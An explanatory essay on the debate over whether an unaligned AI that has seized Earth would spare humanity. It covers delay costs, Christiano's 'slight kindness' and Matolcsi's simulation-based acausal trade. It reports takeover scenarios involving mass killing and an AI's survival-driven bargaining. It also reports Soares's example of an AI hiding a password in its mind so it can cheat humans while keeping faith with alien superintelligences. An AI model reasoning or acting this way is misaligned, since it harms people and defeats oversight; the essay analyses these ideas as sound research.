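# Competing claims on the small share of resources an unaligned AI might give away

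## What an unaligned AI might leave for others, and who might ask for it

Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about whether humans will keep control of the systems they build. A smaller debate, carried on largely in internet forums, assumes that they fail. In this scenario, an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what humans would endorse, has taken control of Earth and nobody can stop it. It can use the matter and energy of the solar system, and eventually of many galaxies, as it likes. The debate is about whether it would leave any of this for anyone else.

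An unaligned AI's discretionary share is the fraction of its resources it would spend on the wishes of others. It might give that share away because it cares a little about someone, or trade it for something it wants more. Humanity may have to compete for this share. Some people find it reassuring that humanity could survive on a very small share, but the AI could give up the same amount just as easily for other purposes.

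Even if an unaligned AI spared humanity and left it Earth, humanity would lose nearly everything else it might have reached. The AI might also kill a great many people before sparing the rest, if it were racing to seize power before someone stopped it.

### What sparing Earth would cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that unaligned AI would kill everyone, calculated how much an AI would give up by granting one version of the request. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. It could leave a hole so that daylight still reached Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, or one part in 2.2 billion, so the AI would give up that fraction of the Sun's output.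 The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77.

Yudkowsky meant the comparison to refute the argument that an AI would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Leaving a hole in the shell to let sunlight reach Earth would slightly reduce the energy it collects, and the AI will accept that loss only if it has some reason to. Humans could not trade their labor for that sunlight either, since the AI could almost certainly use it to produce more of what it values than humans could. Arnault can afford $77 for any one thing, but he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, so a request does not get priority just because it is small.

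Leaving Earth habitable would probably set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. To spread through space, an AI might do best to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes, which would make Earth uninhabitable. Working around the humans, or building the factory on Mars, could take longer, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The AI's delay cost is what it permanently loses by starting later. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within the region that something leaving Earth today could ever affect, even at the speed of light, and that this region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, or about three galaxies.

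*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), the fullest recent case for hope, borrows this figure and adds a less favorable one. It supposes that alien civilizations are expanding toward Earth, so that each year of delay also lets them take territory. Matolcsi thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common than that, one of them would already have taken Earth. He concludes that a year's delay loses the AI at most one part in 100 million. That bound is rough, but only its order of magnitude matters here. Because volume goes with the cube of distance, a sphere of that radius that loses one light-year on every side loses about three parts in 100 million, and the distance is itself a judgment of probability.

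| What the AI gives up | Fraction lost | Fraction of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 in 10 billion | The Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| One year, no rivals in space | 1 in 5 billion | The galaxies within reach | Ord |
| One year, aliens expanding | at most about 1 in 100 million | What the AI could reach before meeting them | Matolcsi |

The fractions in the top two rows are both a few parts in ten billion, but the hole in the Dyson sphere is measured against the Sun's output and a year of delay against the whole affectable universe. By Ord's figures, Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, while all the stars in the affectable universe put out about 4 × 10⁴⁶. The hole would give up about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that larger total, and a single year of delay would lose some forty billion billion times as much. So for an AI with ambitions beyond the solar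 system, the argument over how much it would give up is mostly about how long humans would delay it, and whether it is in a hurry at all.

An unaligned AI might not lose much by delaying its expansion into space. Ord sees little reason to rush. Waiting a million years would forfeit only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and spending a year on making spacecraft faster would make up for the delay if their speed improved by one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi similarly argues that the AI would be wise to think for a while before launching probes it might lose control of. If it was going to wait anyway, sparing humans would add little to its losses.

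Whether one part in 5 billion is a lot also depends on what the AI wants. Some goals have linear returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the one before. The stock example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, which will give up one part in 5 billion only for something that gets it more paperclips than it could make with that share. An AI that wanted to survive, or to complete some large but limited task, would lose little by giving up its last few galaxies, so it should be easier to bargain with.

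### How someone absent could pay

An AI that has defeated humans could take anything they might offer it. Anyone who offers it something in exchange for sparing them must therefore be somewhere else, and much of the debate concerns trading partners the AI will never meet. Such an exchange is called an acausal trade, in which the parties cannot communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other does.

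Suppose that Anna and Boris live on separate islands, and no boat or message ever passes between them. Anna wants as many trees as possible, on either island, and Boris wants as many stone towers. On Anna's island, giving up one tree would make room for ten towers. On Boris's, giving up one tower would leave ten trees standing. If both make the sacrifice, Anna gains nine trees overall and Boris gains nine towers. Anna's choice does not cause Boris's. Her sacrifice is worthwhile only because each can predict the other well, and because Boris would fell his ten trees if he predicted that she would refuse. If he would leave them standing whatever she did, she should keep her own tree.

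One possible trading partner for the AI is humanity in another branch of history. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch, so humanity may have kept control of its AI in some branches and lost it in others. The humans who kept control cannot send anything to another branch, but they can give an AI in their own branch what it wants, on the understanding that its counterpart elsewhere spares the humans there.

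Physicists and philosophers give each branch a weight, called its measure. If an event had a 90% chance of going one way, the branches where it went that way together have nine times the measure of the rest. Some writers also use measure for any collection of worlds whose outcomes they want to add up because, as Matolcsi points out, simple counting may not work in an infinite universe. An AI that adds up its results across all branches would gain correspondingly little from resources it receives in branches of very low measure.

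The survivors already know that they survived, so they seem to have no reason to keep their side of the deal. Philosophers discuss a simpler case with the same structure. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him on arrival. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying, but if you would refuse for that reason, the driver will leave you behind. Under updateless decision theory, you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you were in, so you should pay. By the same reasoning, the survivors should keep their side of the deal if they would have agreed to it before they knew whether they would survive.

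One commenter under Matolcsi's essay no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he still thought it better than any other specific theory he knew. Another cared only about the world that turned out to be real, and saw no independent reason to stay bound by what an earlier self would have wanted.

Simulators give the AI a more self-interested reason to behave well. A simulator is a civilization or an AI that runs simulated worlds and can reward the AIs inside them. An AI that has just taken over might be unable to tell whether its own world is simulated. If simulated takeovers far outnumber real ones, it should suspect that it is in a simulation and do whatever it thinks the simulators would reward. Matolcsi prefers to argue in terms of simulations because he finds acausal trade easy to get confused about, but he thinks the two are basically the same. In both, people in luckier worlds give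 up resources to save people in unluckier ones.

### The claimants

Anyone who wants the AI to use resources in a certain way is a claimant, and a claimant who offers something in return is a bidder. The humans living under the AI are only claimants, because they want to be left alive on a habitable planet but have nothing to offer for it. They can, however, leave evidence about what people like them would trade for elsewhere. Matolcsi wrote his essay largely in the hope that a future AI would read it and conclude that civilizations like ours keep their side of such trades. Several commenters doubted that anything people do today could bind their descendants, who might prefer to keep the planets.

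This hope depends mainly on bids from humans in surviving branches. Matolcsi proposes that they run simulations of AI takeovers and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that spares its Earth. They would be bidding on behalf of people they never meet, using some resources that could have gone to their other projects.

Other AIs could also bid for a share. If unaligned AIs have won in many branches, each controls vast resources and cares what happens in places it cannot reach. It might want more paperclips there, or more of something no human would think to want. One commenter pointed out that an AI that expected to win could also reverse the simulation argument by simulating its own youth after its victory, so that its younger self would expect to be free to pursue its goals.

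Other simulators might create a world to test how efficiently an AI pursues its own goals, or for reasons nobody on Earth has imagined, and they might be indifferent to the humans in it. Matolcsi lists this as one way his hope could fail, though he doubts that many other explanations for a simulated Earth would be as plausible as a successful humanity having built it.

Aliens close enough to meet the AI in space would compete with it for territory, so the AI would lose more by delaying its expansion. They could also trade with it in the ordinary way. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that kind aliens might buy stored records of human minds. Aliens too far away to ever meet the AI would have to trade with it acausally, like the humans in other branches.

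### How the debate developed

Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson proposed that people publicly promise to have any future friendly AI simulate the hostile AI that might have arisen instead. The friendly AI would switch off the simulated one if it set out to destroy humanity, and let it finish its work if it relented. A real hostile AI that had read the promise could not rule out that it was in such a simulation.

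Later that year, in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson (2007) noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004 with a human villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that a duplicate of him will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson acknowledged that his own scheme could fail in several ways. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its builders might have given it a fixed belief that its world was real. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let anyone manipulate it. He thought the scheme was unlikely to succeed, but not so unlikely that trying it was worthless.

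The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture." The most sustained criticism came from Soares. In 2022 he argued that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would still give humans nothing unless doing so got it more of what it wanted. He also argued that it would not yield to threats, and that any friends of humanity would face competing offers. In 2023 he added that a merely indifferent AI would have no reason to choose between the Sun's energy and the energy in living things, since it could take both.

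In September 2024, Yudkowsky published his argument about sunlight. It revived discussion of the opposing case, associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that an AI would need only the slightest kindness to give up such a small share of its resources. At the end of the month, Matolcsi published his reply to Soares, which removed the threats from the scheme. An AI that refused to cooperate would still get a server to run on, and one that cooperated would be rewarded. Matolcsi thought an AI could welcome this bargain.

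A May 2025 post asked whether civilizations should randomize their choices if one survivor could rescue the others. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that an AI's industrial expansion would kill people by default, and that much depends on whether its motive to keep them alive outweighs the trouble of doing so. He also raised a possibility that discussions of paperclips had tended to obscure. Because humans feature so heavily in AI training, an AI might develop preferences about humans in particular, and might want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. He thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, but not negligible.

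Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, later objected that humans would fight back rather than die as bystanders to an industrial boom, and so expected either relatively few deaths or extinction. In February 2026 other writers linked Matolcsi's essay to the questions of whether AIs that seek reward would respond to rewards from far away, and whether treating AIs well could weaken their motive to take over.

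## The view that humanity's claim is cheap enough to be met

An AI would lose so little by sparing humanity that even a weak reason might be enough. Paul Christiano thinks the AI could have such a reason if it cared even slightly about the people on Earth. David Matolcsi thinks a more successful civilization could give it one by offering something in return. Both object to the confident prediction that an AI takeover would kill everyone, though neither expects a takeover to go well.

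### Slight kindness

Christiano made his argument in 2023, in comments on two of Nate Soares's essays. He defines kindness as caring whether existing weak agents get what they want, and measures it by the fraction of its resources an agent would use to help them. He gives the example of people's attitudes to cows. People have tastes in how cows should look, which they could satisfy better by designing new cow-shaped objects, but Christiano thinks they also care a little about what existing cows want. They kill cows when it serves a real purpose, but would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

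He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would fall below one part in a trillion, and he could not see what justified such confidence. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone can examine, and he put their kindness above one part in a million. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Human societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

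He also thinks that such small preferences are easy to acquire and hard to lose. If an AI's preferences are a messy collection of many parts, each part adds to the chance that the AI is a little kind. Competition would do little to remove that kindness, because spending a trillionth of its resources on humans puts an AI at almost no disadvantage.

By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as their need to trade favors and their use of empathy to understand one another, and concluded that an AI was very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano argued that if ten separate things each push a species toward kindness, then kindness does not depend on one rare coincidence, and different accidents will push other minds toward it. AI systems, for instance, learn by imitating people, and their developers reward them for appearing kind. He accepted one argument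 on the other side. Evolution stopped shaping humans while they were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and enough training in situations where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it. He thought considerations like these could lower the probability of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but nowhere near zero.

A trillionth of an AI's resources is probably too little to save the planet, though. If a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion, as Ord estimates, a trillionth covers less than two days. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by something more like a month than a year, and a month's delay would lose about 17 trillionths. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as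 uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth. So an AI with the least kindness considered in this debate might keep people only as uploads, and it would have to be somewhat kinder to keep them on Earth. An AI as kind as Christiano thinks humans are would be willing to give up about 60,000 times what a month's delay loses.

Christiano still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. An AI fighting rivals of similar strength might win a much larger share of resources by moving a few days faster, and it would not slow down to protect bystanders. A weaker AI might kill people to carry out its threats, or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting. An AI in full control would not have these reasons to kill people. Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's argument, pointed out that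 such an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human for much less than a trillionth of its resources.

In his notes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction is around 25%. He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone offered them something in return, and 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. It could fail if the AIs were too impatient to accept even a month's delay, were too busy racing one another, or simply never acted on it. He notes that human organizations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. A small motive would also do little to limit the killing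 during the takeover itself, in which he expects about a quarter of the people not killed by industrial expansion to die.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and others can start from the same framework and reach very different conclusions. One reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, and gave only 1% to kindness acquired in training. The reader argued that developers would have to succeed at a great deal of alignment work to make an AI care about humans in a way that survived its becoming superintelligent, and that developers who had succeeded at that much would probably not have lost control. Christiano had already answered a version of this argument by saying that humans have some kindness even though evolution made no effort to produce it.

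Soares replied that caring slightly is easier than caring in the right way. He granted that if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if he could spend the same $5 on fish that would eventually learn the meaning of friendship. An AI with a faint interest in humans could likewise find a similar use for its trillionth that it liked better.

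In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them, just as people who love nature would probably still remove its parasites if they could. The AI might also grant every wish that fit within some small budget of resources, with no safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction.

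The objection that an AI might use humanity's share of resources on an altered version of humans is better than the claim that it would not care at all, because it applies however small a share humans could live on. Christiano's definition excludes that kind of interest, however, so the disagreement is about how often an AI that takes some interest in humans would take the right kind. Humans are the only example either side has of minds powerful enough to choose, and the kindness of one species is weak evidence for an answer.

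### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* would work even on an AI with no kindness. A civilization that has kept control of its AI and settled a large part of the universe simulates many worlds that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are detailed enough that an AI just clever enough to take over cannot tell these worlds from real ones. If no simulation is convincing enough, the civilization can use real planets, each under a dome of false stars, and wait for life to evolve there.

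When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It then has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. The simulators' own superintelligent AIs check whether these changes will last. If so, the simulators reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it does not torture anyone. If it harms the humans instead, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

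The AI also has to rewrite its code early, before it becomes much more intelligent and before it tries to find out whether its world is a simulation. A real AI would eventually become fairly sure that it was real, since hardly anyone would bother to simulate all the galaxies it was colonizing. But by then it would already have made itself unable to harm the humans.

Matolcsi's clearest example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose successful civilizations simulate nine takeovers for every one that really happens, and the AI cannot tell which of the ten it is in. If its world is real, sparing the humans loses it one planet, and it keeps the rest of the universe either way. If its world is a simulation, sparing them loses it no real planets and could gain it ten.

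| | Real world (1 chance in 10) | Simulation (9 chances in 10) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spares the humans | Loses 1 planet | Gains 10 planets | Gains 8.9 planets |
| AI takes Earth | No change | No change | No change |

With these payoffs, the AI should spare the humans if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is greater than one in eleven. The ratio of nine to one is an illustration, and Matolcsi admits that he made up the figure of ten planets too. If the AI thought that humans had been unlikely to succeed, the simulators could compensate by running more simulations. If it also cared about delay, ten planets would be far too few, and the simulators would have to offer more than it expected to lose by waiting.

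Matolcsi lists the rewards he would give an AI for different outcomes. An AI that left humanity alone would get his ten planets, minus something for everyone it killed while taking over. He would still give two planets to an AI that kept some population alive and free, or that killed everyone physically but ran conscious copies of them. He would give another ten for improving Earth in ways its inhabitants did not much mind. Soares had objected that nobody knows how to tell an AI what humans really want. Matolcsi thinks nobody would have to, because the AI only needs to predict which actions would be rewarded, and its training would have given it plenty of practice at that.

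An AI that cared only about its own survival might give up much more. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, perhaps with a safeguard to protect the old AI. If it only spared the humans, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most a 25% chance.

Soares argued that the survivors will struggle to work out which AIs to reward and with what, since some AIs will want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi's simulators can see what each AI wants before they reward it. They only need to simulate different kinds of AI in roughly the proportions in which civilizations like theirs produce them.

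One commenter thought the simulations were a distraction and that a direct trade between branches would work better. Matolcsi agreed that an AI that maximized its expected number of paperclips would not care whether the survivors ran a million simulations with a reward of ten planets in each, or one with a reward of ten million. He would still run the million, because he was not sure that the first AI to take over would reason so consistently. An AI that ignored a small chance of an enormous reward might still cooperate if it thought it was almost certainly in a simulation.

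The simulators would also be responsible for many simulated people. Matolcsi suggests using unconscious replicas or volunteers playing a part, or, if the AI would notice that, giving everyone a good afterlife. The simulated AI has to be capable of consciousness, because otherwise any conscious AI would know that its world was real. But an AI that found its existence miserable, and could never become glad of it, might infer that no decent simulator would have created it and conclude that it could safely kill everyone.

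The arithmetic is sound, but an AI might not act on it. Matolcsi points out that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up a real planet for the sake of hypothetical simulators, and an AI might be like them. His scheme would also do little to reduce the violence of a takeover. If weapons of mass destruction made an AI more likely to seize power before its rivals, the deduction from its ten planets would not stop it from using them. He agrees with Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of billions of deaths.

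### Why people might pay more than a planet is worth

The trade can benefit both sides because they value planets differently. A paperclip maximizer values Earth no more than any other planet of its size, while many people would gladly give up several empty planets to save Earth, because everyone they love lives there. A civilization that owned billions of planets would be giving up only a tiny fraction of them.

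Matolcsi thinks that enough people now care about the survival of their friends and families to raise one part in ten million of humanity's future resources for such payments "quite easily." Ord counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so that share would be about 2,000 galaxies. This would cover a year's delay many times over, and it is an absurdly large amount to offer for one planet. A rival with linear returns who wanted Earth's matter would have no reason to offer more than a planet's worth of its own resources, so humanity's friends should be very hard to outbid if Earth went to the highest bidder.

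Their attachment may not last, however, once their own Earth is safe. Matolcsi thinks that after a million years of safety he might decide ten good planets were too much to give up for one, so he wants to commit himself now. One commenter added that people find it easy to give up small fractions of their money partly because they run out of good ways to spend it. Future people who could turn every extra galaxy into more of what they ultimately valued would miss one part in a hundred million much more.

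Soares doubted that the survivors would want the trade, since he guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. Another commenter found this astronomically wrong. They would rather be certain of a utopia for 100 million people, including their own loved ones, than accept a 99% chance of human extinction for a 1% chance of anything else. Matolcsi does not need to settle whose values are typical, because people who think like this commenter could give up part of their own share without taking anything from those who think like Soares.

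### What Arnault's $77 leaves out

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, who does not give $77 to whoever asks, seems to contradict all this. Several readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one estimate. According to one commenter, an earlier version of the comparison used Bill Gates and addressed this by saying that Gates gives to causes he has chosen, which don't include the person asking. Another reader thought the request was different because humans would be asking to keep something they already had, and an AI could agree to that without also having to grant billions of strangers' wishes.

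But Yudkowsky was claiming only that Arnault's wealth does not by itself give him a reason to pay. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares makes a similar point about horses. Some horses survived being replaced by cars because people like having them. He argues that humans could survive in the same way only if the AI liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could build from their bodies. An AI that is indifferent to humans will not set aside even a trillionth of its resources for them.

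Christiano and Matolcsi can accept all of this. Christiano doubts that the AI would be completely indifferent, and Yudkowsky explicitly exempts an AI with some fondness for life on Earth from his argument. Matolcsi assumes complete indifference and proposes a trade. Yudkowsky considers only trades in which humans sell the AI something of their own, which he compares to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault can buy the cookie for less elsewhere. The AI has no such alternative to Matolcsi's offer, because only someone who controls planets in another branch can provide them.

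Matolcsi also does not rely on the AI to keep a promise. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not give up even small amounts of resources to honor a deal with humans. Humans cannot read its mind well enough to tell whether it is honest, so it would gain nothing by being honest, just as a used-car dealer gains nothing by offering good cars to a customer who cannot tell them from broken ones. But they think two superintelligences that could inspect each other could make deals that both would keep. Matolcsi's simulators have superintelligent AIs that inspect the AI before it gets its planets, so the argument hardly counts against his proposal, though it does count against deals that people might try to make with an AI in a laboratory today.

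Greenblatt complained that Soares and Yudkowsky kept arguing against the wrong claim. Soares's 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* begins with the suggestion that an AI might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies. Greenblatt noted that it switches halfway through to whether an AI would hand over half the universe. He agreed with Soares that it would not. But he thought an unaligned AI was fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want, and he found nothing in the essay that refuted this. He did not think this guaranteed a pleasant future, since hundreds of millions might die in the fighting, and the AI might then round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

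Soares had by then conceded part of this. In the discussion of his 2023 essay, he said he had meant only to show what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that he was not confident humanity would miss out on a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had given such futures little thought because he thought they mattered so little compared with losing the rest of the universe. Shulman replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

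Greenblatt's complaint is mostly fair when it comes to small shares, but the 2022 essay offers one argument near its end that applies to them. Soares wrote that anyone rich enough to pay an AI to spare humanity would have a great many other things to spend the money on.

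## The view that other bidders would outbid humanity's friends

Humanity's friends would also face competition from other buyers. Nate Soares accepts that an AI might sell things to someone far away, and that surviving humans might be among the customers, but he expects them to be a small minority. In his 2022 essay, he grants that some copies of our world are simulations, though he thinks they count for little beside the physical ones, and he says there is "no particular reason" to expect the simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi thought this passage of the essay came closest to a real objection.

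*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes competition that starts while the AI is still confined. In its example, some humans have locked up a paperclip maximizer and will release it only in return for half the universe. If another laboratory is close to building a similar system, that second AI can ask for less than half, and the first may make a deal with it and leave the humans out.

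Soares also thinks an AI could deal honestly with powerful traders while cheating weak ones. It could hide a password in a part of its mind that humans could not understand. An alien superintelligence would find the password and repeat it back, proving that the alien understood the AI well enough to tell whether the AI would keep its word. The AI would then cooperate with the alien and cheat the humans.

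Soares doubts that many other traders would shun an AI for behaving like this. He compares cheating people who cooperate without being able to spot a cheat to cheating a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. To deter the AI, a boycott would also have to take more from it than the half universe it had gained. If the humans had asked only for their own planet, a much weaker boycott would be enough.

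### Winners in other branches

Soares gives the example of a rival bidder that wants staples, an AI that has won in another doomed branch. It offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer here will turn its last planet into staples. Its branch also has greater measure than the one where humans survived, so its planets count for more. Soares added that he did not expect most of the competing offers to come from simulators.

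His reason seems to be that such a trade doesn't need simulations. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible cares only about what it gets in return, and anyone with planets to spare can offer them without simulating anybody. If humans survive in as few branches as Soares believes, unaligned AIs own most of the planets that anyone could offer.

But the staple offer doesn't work if both AIs have linear returns and weight planets by measure. When the two branches have equal measure, the staple AI gives up two planets to gain one. When the paperclip AI's branch has three times the measure, the staple AI gains from the trade, but the paperclip AI gives up the equivalent of three planets to gain two. Whatever one AI gains, the other loses, so both can benefit only if a planet is worth more to the AI that receives it than to the one that gives it up. That could happen if some planets were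 better suited to making staples, or if the staple AI had already made so many staples in its own branch that it preferred a few in another.

Humans value Earth far more than any other planet. A reader asked why a paperclip maximizer would not copy Matolcsi's scheme and reward young AIs that changed their goals to making paperclips. The reply was that few AIs would have anything in our world they wanted to protect as much as humans want to protect Earth, so AIs would find it hard to outbid humans for it. AIs with linear returns could still make other trades, such as agreeing to produce objects that serve as both paperclips and corkscrews.

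This answers Soares's example fairly well, but some AIs might still have strange attachments of their own. An AI that had learned about humans before it took over might be attached to Earth for reasons humans would not like.

### Simulators with other aims

Matolcsi raised a similar worry about his own scheme. There may be so many good reasons to simulate our world that a successful humanity no longer stands out as a likely simulator. The AI might then stop guessing and do what it wanted anyway, or it might try to please whichever simulators it thought most likely, who might not be friendly to humans.

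He thinks this is quite unlikely. An AI that wonders who would simulate Earth on the brink of building advanced AI should first consider civilizations that came from Earth. Some of these will be human and others will be unaligned AIs that replaced humans, but he thinks the humans have at least as much reason to be interested. So he thinks the chance that the simulators are friendly is at least as high as the chance that humanity, rather than an unaligned AI, ends up with the universe. That minimum is very low if, as Soares thinks, humans survive in hardly any branches.

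But the scheme might work even if most simulators did not care about humans. Suppose again that there are nine simulations for every real takeover. Humanity's friends run only two of the nine and offer Matolcsi's ten planets, while the simulators behind the other seven offer nothing whatever the AI does. By sparing the humans, the AI would lose one planet in one case out of ten and gain ten planets in two, for an average gain of 1.9 planets. Indifferent simulators can shrink the gain, but only simulators who would reward the AI for taking Earth could turn it into a loss. In this example, two of the seven would have to offer ten planets each.

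One reader who largely agreed with Matolcsi thought the objection probably failed for AIs with linear returns and a sensible decision theory. The trade should work with such AIs as long as everyone who wants to save young civilizations offers more in total, weighted by measure, than the AIs would lose by sparing them.

An AI that acted only on the most likely possibility would be much worse for humanity, as Matolcsi's later essay *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) illustrates. The Solomonoff prior is part of an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out Paul Christiano's argument that outsiders could manipulate this method. One of the short programs might describe a simple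 universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If those inhabitants want people here to act in a certain way, they have an incentive to alter their simulation to change the predictions people rely on.

Matolcsi thinks the argument does not depend on this particular method. In his version, humans are deciding whether to go to war with an alien neighbor or give in to its demands. They ask an honest, superintelligent oracle which choice their president will approve of when looking back in ten years. By any ordinary calculation, the humans would win the war.

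But the oracle realizes that simulating an oracle facing a momentous question would take little computation, because only the oracle and its observations need to be simulated. Civilizations that wanted to influence real oracles could run millions of such simulations, so it concludes that it is probably in one. It then works out what the simulators are likely to want. In the story, the aliens' values happen to be more common among civilizations than human values. The simulators will therefore show an approving president to any oracle that recommends giving in, so the oracle recommends giving in.

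Human values lose in this story because they are unusual, whereas Matolcsi's essay two months earlier treated friends of humanity as the AI's most natural guess. He stipulates which values are common, so the story is not evidence that humans would be outnumbered, but it does show how much depends on the way an AI reasons. The oracle only predicts what it will observe, so the most common kind of simulator determines its answer, however much others would have offered. Matolcsi thinks reasoning this way was probably the biggest mistake. An agent that weighed each case by its importance would care most about the real one, in which large parts of a universe are at stake. If few civilizations cared about humans, humanity's friends would be outnumbered, but they could still win an auction for one planet if they wanted it badly enough.

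In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth came to give the original argument some credence, though he still has many reservations. He thinks Solomonoff's method might be open to attack because it ignores that any real predictor runs on a computer inside the world it is predicting. He admits that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least for some time.

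If simulations can easily sway an AI, others besides humanity will use them too. Matolcsi had hoped to persuade an AI concerned only with its own survival to hand over power. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a commenter pointed out that other simulators would want the same AI's resources and would outbid one another until the deal was no longer a bargain for anyone. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his scheme would probably fail. He still saw some chance that such an AI would think of humanity before any other simulator, in which case it might spare Earth before making ill-advised deals with the rest.

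### The AI's simulations of itself

An unaligned AI could also run simulations. One commenter imagined that after wiping out humanity, it might simulate many young AIs on the verge of taking over and leave them free to pursue their goals. The simulations could be short and crude, since they would only have to fool a young AI. If humans had been unlikely to win, the AI would have won in nearly all the branches, so it would have far more resources for simulations than humans would.

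Suppose, for example, that humans win in one branch in a thousand and run a million simulations there, an average of a thousand per branch across all branches. If the AI runs 100,000 in every branch where it wins, human simulations will make up only about 1% of the total. A young AI could then be about 99% sure that no human was waiting to reward it, even though the AI runs only a tenth as many simulations per winning branch as humans do.

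A defender of Matolcsi's scheme replied that the AI would have to reward the young AIs inside the simulations as well as run them, and that the rewards would take more resources. The defender argued that an AI with linear returns would have no reason to match what humans would offer for Earth.

The reply is right about a paperclip maximizer. In simulations run by the older AI, nothing the younger AI does to the simulated humans gains or loses it any real planets. In simulations run by humans, it gains ten planets if it spares them. Adding more worlds where nothing is at stake changes the odds but not which choice is better for the younger AI. The older AI could offer its younger self paperclips for taking Earth, but the older AI would have made those paperclips anyway.

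But an AI that ignored small probabilities would disregard the possibility of being in a human-run simulation, because the extra simulations would make it seem too unlikely. Matolcsi wanted to run many simulations partly to persuade such AIs, so the extra ones would defeat much of his purpose.

They might also appeal to an AI that mainly wanted to survive. Matolcsi worried that such an AI would conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times, and grant every copy eternal life. He didn't know whether it would prefer this to handing over power to a successor with human values. He still thought it should spare Earth, because doing so would take very little of its resources and would make it more likely to survive if it was in a simulation run by humans.

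The commenter who described this contest doubted that it would be necessary. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, the two might agree that Alice gets nearly all of it and Bob gets a slice in proportion to his small chance of winning. Bob cannot get a bigger slice by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Humanity's slice would likewise depend on its chance of winning and on how much it would offer in return. The commenter saw no reason why that should get humanity a billion years on Earth, or a year, or an hour.

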